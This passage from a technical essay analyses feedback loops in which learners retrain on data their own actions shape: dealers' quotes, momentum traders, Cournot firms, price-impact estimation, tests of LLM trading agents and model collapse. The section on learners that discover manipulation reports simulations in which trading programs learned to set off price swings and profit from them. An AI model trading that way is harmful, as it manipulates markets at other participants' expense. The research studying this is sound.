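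The figures are rough, however. Nagarajan and Ashok had no records of individual dealers' trades. They inferred half-spreads partly from the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, and scaled the response of informed clients by ratios from earlier research. The crisis estimate rests on 74 days, for which their fit found no response of volume to price. Someone with dealers' records could follow their method to calculate the modulus, but they did not test whether real quotes become unstable when the modulus passes 1.

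### Competition as an amplifier

Several dealers who share the same informed clients can be unstable together even if each would settle alone. Suppose two dealers each have a modulus of 0.786, and a wider quote from either reduces the informed volume of both equally. If both widen by 1 cent, each loses twice as much informed volume as it would if only one had widened, and tightens by 1.57 cents at the next refit. If one widens and the other tightens by the same amount, the effects cancel. The instability therefore arises when all dealers widen and tighten together.

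With N dealers, the modulus grows by a factor of 1 + κ(N − 1), where κ ranges from 0 for separate clients to 1 for a fully shared pool. The simulation used κ = 1.

| Dealers | Predicted modulus | Measured modulus | Measured amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.786 | – |
| 2 | 1.571 | 1.369 | 1.74 times |
| 3 | 2.357 | 2.480 | 3.16 times |

When the dealers moved in opposite directions, the measured slope was about 0.003, close to the predicted zero. All these results come from a single set of random numbers. The amplification is large enough to be believable, but the table can't show whether the rule's predictions are slightly too high or too low.

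The rule holds only if one dealer's widening of its quote also reduces the informed volume reaching the others, as might happen if clients gave up on a trade once dealing became too expensive. But Nagarajan and Ashok also write that the displaced volume goes to the other dealers. Taken literally, this means that when all dealers widened together, each would gain some of the clients the others had lost, and competition would dampen the common swing instead of amplifying it. The simulated market follows the rule, but whether bond clients do is an empirical question. If they do, a modulus of 0.85 in calm markets would make even two dealers unstable, a prediction that could be tested against records of real quotes.

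Competition has a similar effect in Cournot's much older model, where firms sell the same product and each chooses the output that would be best if its rivals repeated their last output. With straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit its rivals make. If all n firms make one unit more than their equilibrium output, each then makes (n − 1)/2 units less than that output in the next round. The modulus is therefore 0.5 with two firms, 1 with three and 1.5 with four. As Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount, Theocharis proved in 1960 that the equilibrium is stable with two sellers, oscillates with three and is unstable with more. Each firm accounts for its own effect on the price and errs only in predicting its rivals' output.

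Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that competition can also produce chaos. In their example, several hedge funds predict the same price, and their trades push the price away from their predictions. A fund with more capital has more influence. In every round, each fund takes a step to improve its prediction. For any given amount of influence, small enough steps bring all the funds to a stable point, which in this model is also optimal. But for any fixed step size, enough total influence makes the predictions chaotic in some settings. Two almost identical starting points can then lead to predictions that repeatedly move apart and come close again.

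Stability depends on the funds' combined influence, so many small funds can cause the same instability as one large fund. This may partly explain why two strategy traders moved irregularly in the 2022 simulation while a single trader cycled. The comparison is loose because the two traders followed opposite strategies, and traders chose among windows instead of taking small steps.

### Four ways to retrain

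Nagarajan and Ashok then chose settings at which repeated refitting diverges, with a modulus of 1.21. They used a high gain (f = 6) and informed clients who leave only slowly as the quote widens, so defensive widening is less effective. They compared four dealers over ten deployments, starting each from the same random numbers.

| Dealer's method | Final half-spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blind refit to the latest trades | 0.16 | collapses |
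| Correction from the formula | 0.36 | does not settle |
| Correction from a free-form neural network | 0.66 | does not settle |
| Correction from a structured response model | 3.19 | settles |

The correction is this market's version of the performative gradient. Widening the quote by one unit drives away ε units of informed volume, and the dealer would have made h − ψ on each. A blind dealer ignores this effect, so at its stable point it quotes too wide if informed trades are profitable on balance, and too tight if they lose money.

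The neural network had to learn how informed volume responds to the quote. Its first estimate of that slope was −0.84, which had the same sign as the formula's −1.79, but the estimate then changed sign and stayed near zero. Nagarajan and Ashok say that the network had ample capacity but too little information about quotes other than those in use. The dealer with the formula also failed, because it still took the rest of the profit slope from the network.

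The structured model assumes that both kinds of volume follow exponential curves and estimates only the constants. It uses the last 12 deployments and varies the quotes slightly at random so that the data contain some information about the slope. One safeguard limits each move to 35% of the half-spread, and another stops the dealer from steering when the data cannot identify the curves. Nagarajan and Ashok added both after the method failed without them. With them, the dealer's moves shrank from 0.35 to 0.02 as it approached 3.19.

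This is good evidence that a corrected loop can settle where a blind one collapses, but weaker evidence about what a real dealer could achieve, since the simulated clients do follow roughly exponential curves and the structured model started with the right shape. It is also harder to tell whether 3.19 is the best quote. The original formula puts the optimum at 1.64, about half as wide. Nagarajan and Ashok attribute the difference to features the formula omits, and they checked 3.19 against separate fits to fresh simulated data. The dealer passed those checks, but the checks give a range around the optimum instead of an exact value.

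### How far to move at each refit

A dealer can also stabilise the loop without any model of its clients, by moving only a fraction η of the way from the current quote to the refitted one. As with the trader who took smaller steps, this changes the feedback slope from b to 1 − η(1 − b). The dealer's b is −m, so each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − η(1 + m). For a positive η this factor is always below 1, so the loop settles if the factor is also above −1, which requires

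η < 2/(1 + m)

With m = 1.2, the limit is 2/2.2, or about 0.91, so a dealer that moves nine tenths of the way settles, but one that moves the whole way does not. The table shows what happens to a disturbance of 1 unit.

| Fraction moved (η) | Factor per round | Distance in rounds 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | 1, −0.98, 0.96, −0.94, 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1, −0.1, 0.01, −0.001, 0.0001 |
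| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1, 0.78, 0.61, 0.47, 0.37 |

Just inside the limit, the loop is stable in theory but settles too slowly to be much use. At η = 0.9, the disturbance takes 228 rounds to fall to 1% of its size, compared with 2 rounds at η = 0.5. The loop settles fastest at η = 1/(1 + m), here 0.45, which makes the factor zero. Stronger feedback requires smaller moves, so three dealers with a joint modulus of 2.48 would have to move less than 57% of the way for the loop to settle.

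The same algebra appears in Nerlove's *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena* (1958), where farmers adjust their expected price only part of the way towards the latest price. This makes many more farm markets stable than in the original cobweb model, but not all. Poitras reports that Nerlove's estimates for 1909 to 1932 implied stable markets for cotton and corn and an unstable one for wheat. In Cournot's model, n firms settle if they move less than 4/(n + 1) of the way towards their best responses, which is 80% for four firms. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024) credits Fisher with showing how much the speed of adjustment matters when there are several firms.

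Nagarajan and Ashok tested a version of partial updating in which the dealer takes K small steps towards the refitted quote before deploying. Each step leaves a fraction c of the remaining distance, so K steps cover η = 1 − c^K of it. Putting this into the factor above gives their rule for the slope:

μ(K) = −m + c^K · (1 + m)

They measured m = 1.205 and fitted c = 0.661 to the results. The predictions in the next table follow from those two numbers.

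| Steps (K) | Share of the way moved | Predicted size of slope | Measured size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 96% | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 99% | 1.19 | 4.47 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 1.20 | 4.81 |

The rule correctly predicts that the slope changes sign between one and two steps, and that the loop becomes unstable between five and eight. It is much less accurate about the size of the slope, even though Nagarajan and Ashok chose c to fit these measurements. Beyond eight steps it fails altogether. It predicts that the slope never exceeds 1.205 in size, but the measured slopes are nearly four times that. Nagarajan and Ashok attribute this to the simulated market splitting into different patterns of behaviour beyond the threshold, which a straight-line map can't describe. The rule does better in a setting where full refits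 settle, predicting 0.88, 0.68 and 0.36 for one, three and eight steps against measurements of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.37.

Stopping the optimiser early can stabilise a trading firm's loop when it overshoots, without an estimate of price impact. This practical lesson is fairly robust even if the formula isn't. As an earlier section showed, early stopping can't stabilise a loop with positive feedback that diverges in one direction.

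Early stopping is different from refitting less often. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares deploying a model after every small training step with deploying it only after many. Taking many steps brings each deployed model close to a full refit. This requires fewer deployments, which helps when people have to adapt to every new model, but it also brings back the overshooting of a full refit. If the market responds fully to each quote within a week, refitting completely every month instead of every week leaves the modulus unchanged and only makes the swings take longer.

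### Using older data

Pooling old and new data also damps the loop. The trader from the first section puts in 12% of daily volume per percentage point of gain and has a modulus of 1.2. If each backtest covers the last two periods, the trader's successive positions are 12, 4.8, 1.9, 8.0, 6.1 and 3.6% of volume, and they approach the resting value of 5.45%. For a straight-line map with negative feedback, pooling the last n periods equally raises the limit on the modulus from 1 to n.

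For models in general, settling is guaranteed over a smaller range of feedback strengths. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, measure feedback strength somewhat differently, but their limit for refitting on the latest data is also 1. They constructed cases above this limit that fail to settle, so a better proof could not raise it. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit to about 1.155. They also proved convergence for averages over more datasets, but so far without a higher limit.

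Above the threshold, a stable parameter may exist but be hard to find. According to Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, finding one is in general as hard as a class of problems, including computing a Nash equilibrium, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their result avoids this difficulty by letting the learner choose at random among all the models it has used. This mixture is stable if no single model would have done noticeably better on the pooled data, and many standard learning rules achieve this however strong the feedback is.

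In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A learner that refits to the last outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and its squared error is 1 every time. A constant prediction of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes. A learner that refits to all past outcomes predicts their average. Each new outcome pulls that average up if it is below ½ and down if it is above. The prediction therefore approaches ½ and the error approaches ¼, and no constant prediction would have done better.

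A stable mixture is a weaker requirement than a parameter that settles. In the altered profit table from the second section, pooling all past rounds left the shares of the three windows swinging forever. Yet that trader earns 3 in every round, and over a long record no single window has an average pooled profit noticeably above 3. The mixture of past windows is therefore stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition, although its proportions never settle. Whether learners usually fail to converge above the threshold thus depends partly on whether convergence requires a settled parameter or only a stable mixture.

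### What varying the trade size would reveal

Nobody has looked for a threshold in the 2022 simulation, which used only positions of 100 shares. An obvious experiment is to repeat it with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 shares, and with several sets of random numbers. The range should be wide because, if the artificial market obeys the square-root rule, a single share still has a tenth of the impact of 100.

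If the best window responds smoothly to prices, a small trader's window should settle. Just above the trader size at which settling fails, the window should cycle narrowly around its resting value, and the cycle should widen gradually as the trader gets larger. Moving the window only part of the way to the new best value at each refit should remove the cycle.

If the best window jumps between distant values, there would also be a threshold, but it would depend on the gap between the best window and the runner-up. If that gap is 2% in the first backtest, the trader will keep the best window as long as its own orders change the comparison by less than 2%. A slightly larger trader may switch to a distant window, so the first cycle to appear would already be wide. The threshold would vary between sets of random numbers because the gap does. Smaller moves would help much less, since a window halfway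 between two good ones may be bad.

The window might also fail to settle with a single share. That would be the strongest support yet for Mizuta and colleagues' claim, but it could also mean that their market is extremely sensitive. Its ordinary agents mostly follow trends, so one extra order might change the path of prices. To check this, one could give an ordinary agent one extra order at a random moment, with no strategy trader present, and see whether the best window changes. If it usually did, almost any disturbance would move the window, and the feedback between the strategy and its own backtest would explain little of the failure to settle.

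## Whether learning one's own price impact solves the problem

Smaller trades and partial refits weaken the feedback, but the trader still doesn't know what causes it. A more direct remedy is to estimate how far the trader's own orders move the price and allow for this in the backtest. If the parameter keeps moving because the trader is unaware of this price impact, the correction should stop it.

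In a simple case it does. The trader from the first section who puts in 12% of daily volume per percentage point of gain never settles. Each 1% of volume takes 0.1 points off the pattern's gain. Suppose the trader now estimates this effect as k points. At each refit, the trader adds k times the last position to the recorded gain, which gives an estimate of the gain without any trading. The trader then chooses the best position after allowing for the impact of the new trades. With the same risk charge as before, the feedback slope becomes

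b = (k − 0.1) / (2k + 1/12)

| Estimated impact (k) | Slope (b) | Resting position | Score at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 5.45%, not approached | – |
| 0.01 | −0.87 | 5.17% | 1.38 |
| 0.05 | −0.27 | 4.29% | 1.68 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0 | 3.53% | 1.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 2.61% | 1.64 |

Allowing for a tenth of the true impact is enough to make this loop settle, but finding the best position requires an accurate estimate of that impact. The bond dealer with the structured response model settled for much the same reason.

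A trader choosing among windows would have to score each window on the prices that using it would produce. The scores would then no longer depend on the window in use, and the loop would disappear. In the earlier example with windows of 20, 60 and 200 days, every window earns 3 while in use, so a trader who knew this would have no reason to switch. But it is difficult to find out what prices each window would produce.

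### Why a trader's own records mislead

A trader cannot see what the price would have been without an order. Comparing days with large orders to days with small ones does not isolate the order's effect, because a trader's reasons for placing a large order, if they are good, also predict how the price would have moved without it.

Suppose a fund buys 1% of a stock's daily volume for every 0.1 points by which it expects the stock to rise that day. Its forecasts are right on average, and each 1% of volume pushes the price up by a further 0.1 points. On days when the fund buys 3%, the price rises 0.6 points on average, half of it from impact. A regression of price changes on orders then gives 0.2 points per 1% of volume, twice the true figure. In general,

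fitted slope = λ + Cov(s, x) / Var(x)

where λ is the true impact, x the order and s the price change that would have happened anyway. More data of the same kind makes the wrong answer more precise. The error can also go the other way, because a fund that buys stocks while they are falling will underestimate its impact.

In *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) measured this error in a simulated market where hidden information drives both orders and prices. When the information strongly affected prices, the regression overstated impact by 68%. When it had no effect on prices, the regression understated impact by 43%. The understatement occurs because the price in their market responds gradually, so it never fully reflects the short-lived ups and downs in ordinary orders, whereas a large order keeps pushing it in one direction.

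Thumm and Chen trained a neural network on many such markets, and it removed most of the error where hidden information mattered most. Simpler methods did as well or better where hidden information mattered little. Thumm and Chen acknowledge that the trader's records alone cannot identify the impact, so the network's answers depend on real markets resembling the artificial ones. On a separate market simulator, where they could rerun each episode without the order, the network predicted an average impact of 0.38 standard deviations. The measured impact was 0.28, with a wide confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.50. They could not check the network's predictions for real shares and cryptocurrencies this way, because real markets cannot be rerun.

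### Trading at random

A trader can break the link between orders and forecasts by flipping a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. The covariance in the formula is then zero on average, and the fitted slope is the true impact.

The drawback of using random orders is their cost. In the first section's example of the square-root rule, an order for 1% of daily volume moved the price by 0.2%, a tenth of a typical day's move. To measure that 0.2% with a standard error of 0.02%, the trader would need about 10,000 random day-long orders, and would pay for each without expecting any gain.

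Capital Fund Management (CFM), an investment firm in Paris, traded at random as an experiment in 2010 and 2011. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), Jean-Philippe Bouchaud reports that the short-term impact of these trades was indistinguishable from that of the firm's ordinary trades. *The short-term price impact of trades is universal* (Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud, 2017) compares CFM's trades with everyone else's, using 520 million trades in 98 US stocks, and finds no significant difference in short-term impact. Other traders briefly copied a CFM trade and then traded against it for at least the next hundred trades. The information behind CFM's trades showed up in prices only after hundreds of trades.

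A trader can therefore learn a lot about its short-term impact from public data, without making any random trades. This helps less with a backtest that measures returns over days, because over that time the impact fades while the information reaches the price. Partly for this reason, Tóth and colleagues did not trust their own estimates at the longest lags they studied.

A firm can reduce its need for random trades. If it has recorded its forecasts, it can include them in the regression, as CFM does. *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, an article on the news site Risk.net, describes a method by Nicholas Westray and Kevin Webster that fits the model to all of a firm's trades and uses a small set of random ones to decide how strongly to correct it. At the time of the article, they had tried it on simulated data but not in live trading. *Time series experiments and causal estimands*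 (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) develops statistical tests for experiments in which a financial company compared two ways of trading equity futures. Such a comparison can use orders the company wanted to place anyway, but it measures the difference in cost between the two methods, not the full impact of either.

A trader can also learn its price impact while trading. The algorithm in *Statistical Learning with Sublinear Regret of Propagator Models* (2023) alternates between exploring how prices respond and exploiting what it has learned. Neuman, Stockinger and Zhang object in *An Offline Learning Approach to Propagator Models* (2023) that exploring is very expensive, because the trader has to execute real orders badly on purpose. They say this is why most firms estimate impact from existing records.

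### Which errors lose money

Hey and colleagues had favourable data for such an estimate. Their futures orders took two and a half hours on average, while the forecasts behind them typically took much longer than a day to come true, so most of the price change during an order was probably impact. They estimated the exponent c at 0.48, with a standard error of only 0.025, and τ, the time impact takes to fade, at about 0.2 days.

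They then worked out how much impact a trader should accept. Suppose each share has a constant expected gain of α, and the trader keeps impact at a steady level I = λJ^c, where J is a measure of recent trading. The trader earns α − I on each share and trades at a rate proportional to J, so profit is proportional to

αJ − λJ^(1+c)

The derivative is zero where α = (1 + c)·λJ^c, which gives I = α/(1 + c). When c is one half, impact should equal two thirds of the expected gain. If the expected gain is 0.9%, the trader should trade fast enough that impact is 0.6%. Under linear impact (c = 1), the share would be one half.

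A trader with a signal that fades must hurry, and should accept more impact. If the signal fades with a time constant of θ, the best level of impact rises by a factor of 1 + τ/θ. A trader who overestimates τ therefore trades too much. For c = ½, the resulting profit as a share of the best possible is approximately

3r² − 2r³, where r = (1 + estimated τ/θ) / (1 + true τ/θ)

The table applies this to a signal that fades over one day, with a true τ of 0.2 days.

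| Estimated τ (days) | Profit relative to the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0% |
| 2 | −1,250% |

A trader who trades too little can at worst miss the whole profit, but the losses from trading too much have no limit. τ is also hard to estimate from the data. Getting it wrong by a factor of ten reduced the statistical fit by less than 2%, so a value that would ruin the trader fits almost as well as the right one.

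The opposite is true of the exponent. Assuming linear impact halves the fit but usually only shrinks the profit, because the trader thinks large orders cost more than they do and places smaller ones. Too low an exponent makes large orders look cheap and can turn profit into loss. Hey and colleagues recommend choosing, within the margin of error, the values that lead to less trading.

By the same reasoning, good forecasts bias the impact estimate in the safer direction, towards an overestimate. A trader with a constant signal who overestimated square-root impact by 68% would trade about a third of the best amount and keep 64% of the possible profit. If the same trader underestimated it by 43%, they would trade three times the best amount and lose about 1.6 times the possible profit.

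Optimising against an estimated impact model brings back overfitting, because the order schedule that looks cheapest is often one whose cost the model underestimates. Neuman and colleagues show that this can lead to a substantially worse schedule. They add a penalty for uncertainty, which raises the estimated cost of schedules unlike any in the firm's records. They prove that, with sufficiently varied data, the excess cost falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past orders, so halving it takes about four times as many orders.

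### Testing in a market that reacts

Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, trained a trading program in a simulated market for Hong Kong index futures, where other traders react to its trades. Like Balch and colleagues, they ran the market both with and without those trades. Suppose the program starts buying when the price is 100 and pays 101 on average, while the price at the same moments in the run without its trades averages 100.6. Then 0.4 of the extra cost is impact, and the other 0.6 would have arisen anyway.

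The split is exact within the simulator, but the modeller must choose how strongly the simulated market reacts. Olby and colleagues fitted the reaction to historical prices and order imbalances, assuming that other causes of price changes cancel out on average. If informed traders caused some of those imbalances, the simulator has the same bias as a regression of price changes on imbalances.

Generative models learn from data how the market reacts to trades, without a formula for impact. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five neural networks trained to predict the next message in a stock's stream of orders. They fed each network a series of 100 small purchases or sales and measured how the price moved. They also ran a control in which the trades took place but the network got no information about them. The price moved at least three times as far when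 the network received the trades as it did in the control, so most of the impact came from the simulated traders' reactions.

However, the reactions were unrealistic. Across five stocks, the exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, all significantly above one half. For shares in the chip maker AMD, impact was four to seventeen times as strong as in real markets. Real impact also falls by a third or more after the order ends, but none of the networks showed a credible fall. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these simulators are not yet suitable for teaching programs to execute orders. A trader who learned in one would overestimate the cost of large orders and might also learn that waiting for impact to fade is pointless.

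Replaying historical orders avoids inventing other participants' reactions, because the replayed orders do not respond to the trader. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) uses replay and acknowledges this omission. Replay is reasonable for small orders, but a large trader has to choose between a simulated market that does not react and one that may react wrongly.

### How LLM trading agents are tested

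This choice mostly doesn't arise for trading agents built on large language models (LLMs), because their tests leave out self-impact. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems that produce trades and are scored on the results. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported transaction costs, and the same number reported how orders were filled. Even a study that reports both may deduct a cost from each trade while leaving all later prices unchanged. Simulators that work at the level of individual orders do exist for such agents, and the survey mentions one, StockSim.

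Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, notes that many studies assume every order is filled in full at the closing price. Xue tested five LLM-based traders and seven conventional strategies on the same artificial prices under six sets of trading rules. In a volatile market with two assets, the rankings under ideal and more realistic rules had a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.82 in a calm market, though both figures are very uncertain. The ranking can depend heavily on the rules for filling orders even without self-impact, since impact in these tests changes the price an agent pays but never the prices that follow.

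Price impact hardly matters for the accounts in Xue's main test. With $100,000, an agent holds at most about 350 shares of an asset with a volume of about a million shares per period, so its impact is below one basis point. But a thousand such accounts acting on the same model's advice could trade 350,000 shares at once, and tests of a single small account don't measure the impact of those combined trades.

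### Learners that discover manipulation

Learning one's own impact accurately also complicates matters, because a trader who knows how to move prices can profit from moving them. In Mizuta's 2020 study, a learning program had no trading strategy and could only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable sequence of actions. In each of 1,500 generations, it kept the best 400 of 10,000 sequences and recombined and randomly altered the rest. The search took 15 million runs of an artificial market with 900 ordinary agents.

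When the market reacted to its trades, the program learned to manipulate prices. It set off price movements, which trend-following agents extended, and made money from them. When Mizuta ran the same search on fixed prices, the program tended to buy while the price was below the fundamental value. It could not learn manipulation because its orders had no effect on prices.

Mizuta ran the whole search only once, with one set of random numbers. As Mizuta argues, one case is enough to show that a program can discover manipulation without its builder intending it, but it does not show how often this would happen. The program learned a fixed list of trades for one simulated history, and that list would be useless in any other. The ordinary agents also follow trends strongly and never learn from their losses.

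Ignoring one's own price impact therefore has one advantage, but only a partial one. If the recorded prices include the effect of the trader's earlier purchases, a backtest can still reward the trader for having pushed prices up, as with the funds whose inflows inflated their returns.

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a more flexible program in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. Their market has one large institution and 20,000 small traders who tend to follow recent price movements. A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day, and an evolutionary search adjusts the network to increase the institution's final wealth. Over 2,000 trading days, the trained institution produced 8 to 11 price cycles, each lasting about 222 days. Its average return over 20 runs with different random numbers was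 37.7%, while simple strategies based on recent returns lost a little. As in Mizuta's study, the institution profited from price movements that its own trading had helped to create.

This is stronger evidence than a single run, because the trained network stayed profitable with every set of random numbers and a simpler network learned a similar pattern. Some of the training included a bonus for completing cycles, but retraining without it still produced 6 to 11 cycles. But there is only one institution, the small traders never adapt, and the price always drifts back towards a fixed fundamental value.

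### A settled policy in a market that cycles

Zhou and colleagues fixed the network's parameters after training, so the institution's policy (its rule for turning what it observes into trades) did not change during the 2,000 days, but prices kept cycling.

A much simpler rule can do the same. Suppose a trader buys whenever the price is below 100 and sells whenever it is above, and each trade moves the price by 2. At 99 the trader buys, which raises the price to 101. The trader then sells, which lowers it back to 99, and the cycle repeats while the trader's only parameter, 100, stays fixed.

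To explain their cycles, Zhou and colleagues replaced the neural network with a smooth trading rule and reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holding. Without the small traders, a small disturbance grows into a cycle if

κ·Q·g > μ + Q·h / N

On the left, κ is how steeply the price responds to small net orders, Q is the institution's trading capacity, and g is how strongly it buys as the price rises. On the right, μ is how strongly the price returns to its fundamental value, h is how strongly the institution returns to its target holding, and N is the number of shares available. The left side has to be greater than the combined effect of everything that calms the market.

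A square-root impact curve is very steep near zero, so κ is large and small orders can start a swing. The curve flattens for larger orders, which keeps the swing from growing without limit. Cycles begin under this curve once the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3% of the value of the freely traded shares. With linear impact, κ is too small and the equations produce no cycle.

The title's claim that square-root impact is "necessary" goes further than this supports. It rests on the simplified equations, not on retraining the institution in the full market with linear impact. Those equations reproduce the simulated prices only roughly, with a correlation of 0.62 even when they use the network's actual trades. Institutions trained with only 1% capital, below the threshold, still made a profit. The paper also contradicts itself about linear impact. In the abstract, a market of small traders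 with linear impact is unconditionally stable, but in the analysis it is unstable at moderate levels of herding. Real impact probably becomes linear for very small orders, so κ depends on the order size at which this happens, which Zhou and colleagues represent by an assumed level of background noise.

Whatever these details, a policy can settle without prices settling. In both manipulation studies, the search scored each candidate policy in the market that policy produced. The scores did not depend on which policy was in use before, so a repeated search that worked well should find the same policy again or one just as good. Learning about impact can therefore stop the trader's window from repeatedly changing, as it did in Mizuta and colleagues' 2022 study, while prices continue to cycle. A firm that checked only whether its parameters had stopped changing would miss the price cycle, and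 an outsider who saw only prices could not tell whether the policy was changing too.

When several learners each account for their own price impact, their policies may also fail to settle, because each one's best choice still depends on what the others do. The same can happen with four or more firms in Cournot's model.

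## Models trained on copies of their own output

A generative model produces text or images that resemble its training data. Some of this output ends up on the web, where developers collect data for the next version. The next version learns partly from the earlier model's output, much as a trader learns from prices that their own orders have moved. This can cause a loss of variety or accuracy, which researchers call model collapse.

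The momentum trader, however, looks for the window that would have earned the most, and trading on that window can make another one look better, while a generative model only has to reproduce the patterns in its data. Suppose the word "rain" follows "heavy" 30% of the time in human text, but the current model writes it 50% of the time. If each new training set is half human text and half the latest model's output, "rain" follows "heavy" 40% of the time in the next set, and the model trained on it learns to write it that often. The model after that writes it 35% of the time. The figure approaches 30% but never passes it, whereas the trader who put in 12% of daily volume per percentage point of gain kept overshooting.

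### Why copying does not overshoot

Hardt works out the general case for language models. Let P(t) be the probability that the model in round t gives to some next word in some context, P\* the word's probability in human text, and λ the generated share of the training data. With unlimited data, a model trained to predict the next word reproduces the proportions it finds, so

P(t+1) = (1 − λ) · P\* + λ · P(t)

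Subtracting P\* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by λ. The feedback slope is therefore λ, the generated share, which lies between 0 and 1. The trader's alternating swings require a negative slope, so copying alone cannot produce them. With λ = 0.9, about 12% of the original error (0.9^20) remains after 20 rounds. A model that started by writing "rain" 50% of the time would then write it 32.4% of the time.

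The loop also settles on the right value, P\*, because the weights on human text and on the model's output add up to 1. Hardt's penalised predictors, by contrast, recovered only the direction of the stable signal.

Real models cannot reproduce every pattern, even with unlimited data. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's best achievable fit to real data is still a stable point, whatever the mix of real and generated data. At that point the generated data match the model exactly, so training on them does not change it. The trader's stable position size, by contrast, was larger than the optimal one.

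A poor fit does affect how fast the loop settles. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, bound this effect for networks of models that train on one another's output. For a single model with one parameter, the slope has a simple form. If the training set contains w units of generated data for every unit of real data, then

b = w·f / (a + w·f)

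Here a is the curvature of the loss on real data, as in the contraction theorem, and f is its curvature on the model's own output. A model that fits perfectly has a = f, so b is w/(1 + w), which is again the generated share. If a is a quarter of f and half the data is generated, b is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The loop then takes longer to settle, but b stays between 0 and 1 as long as a is positive.

### How much fresh data is enough

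The generated share, λ, may change from one round to the next. The fraction of the initial error left is then the product of all the generated shares so far. Hardt proves that this fraction goes to zero exactly when some round uses only real data or the fresh shares, 1 − λ, add up to infinity. Fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, and 1/(t + 1) of the error is left after t rounds. Fresh shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and the error never falls below half its initial size.

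So far each model has trained only on new data, but developers rarely throw old data away. Suppose each round adds r units of real data and g units of generated data to a pool that keeps everything. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its output leaves the proportions as they were. Only the real units change them, which gives

P(t+1) − P\* = (1 − r/N) · (P(t) − P\*)

where N is the size of the enlarged pool. After t rounds N is roughly (r + g)·t, so round t removes a fraction r/((r + g)·t) of the error. Over many rounds these fractions add up to about r/(r + g) times the natural logarithm of t, and the error therefore falls as

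t^(−r/(r+g))

With r = 1 and g = 9, the error left after 1,000 rounds is about 1,000^(−0.1), or half. The exact figure depends on the pool's starting size, and is 52% if the pool began with 10 units and 79% if it began with 1,000. A model trained only on the newest data, with the same mix of one real unit to nine generated ones, would get down to 12% in 20 rounds. A model trained on the pool that began with 10 units would need about two billion rounds to reach the same level.

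Keeping old data looks like a mistake in this comparison because the comparison assumes unlimited samples and an initial pool that misrepresents human text. If the initial pool is accurate, there is no error to correct, and keeping old data protects the model against a different danger.

### What happens without fresh data

If a model trains only on its own output, λ is 1 and the formula reduces to P(t+1) = P(t). With infinite data, every model is therefore a stable point, however bad it is, and the first model's errors persist in every later model.

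The proportions in a finite sample differ by chance from those the model would produce on average, and the next model learns the difference. With a slope of 1, nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate as drift.

Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to its own samples shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose a learner draws 100 samples from a normal distribution and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It then draws 100 samples from the fitted distribution, fits again, and so on. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so each fitted variance is on average only 99/100 of that distribution's variance. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about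 37%, of the original.

The mean also wanders. Its expected squared error and the expected variance always add up to the original variance, so the error grows by as much as the variance shrinks. The last column of the table gives the results when 10% of each sample is fresh.

| Refits | Expected variance, no fresh data | Typical error of the mean (original standard deviations) | Expected variance, 10% fresh data |
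|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.10 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.31 | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 95% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.98 | 95% |

Most runs keep less variance than the second column shows, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. After 100 refits, the median variance is only about 13% of the original. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 refits is still 99% of the original.

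Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100%. Even so, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor, and factors that average 1 can still reduce it. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 75%. Unlike an ordinary random walk, the variance cannot recover once it reaches zero, because all samples are then identical.

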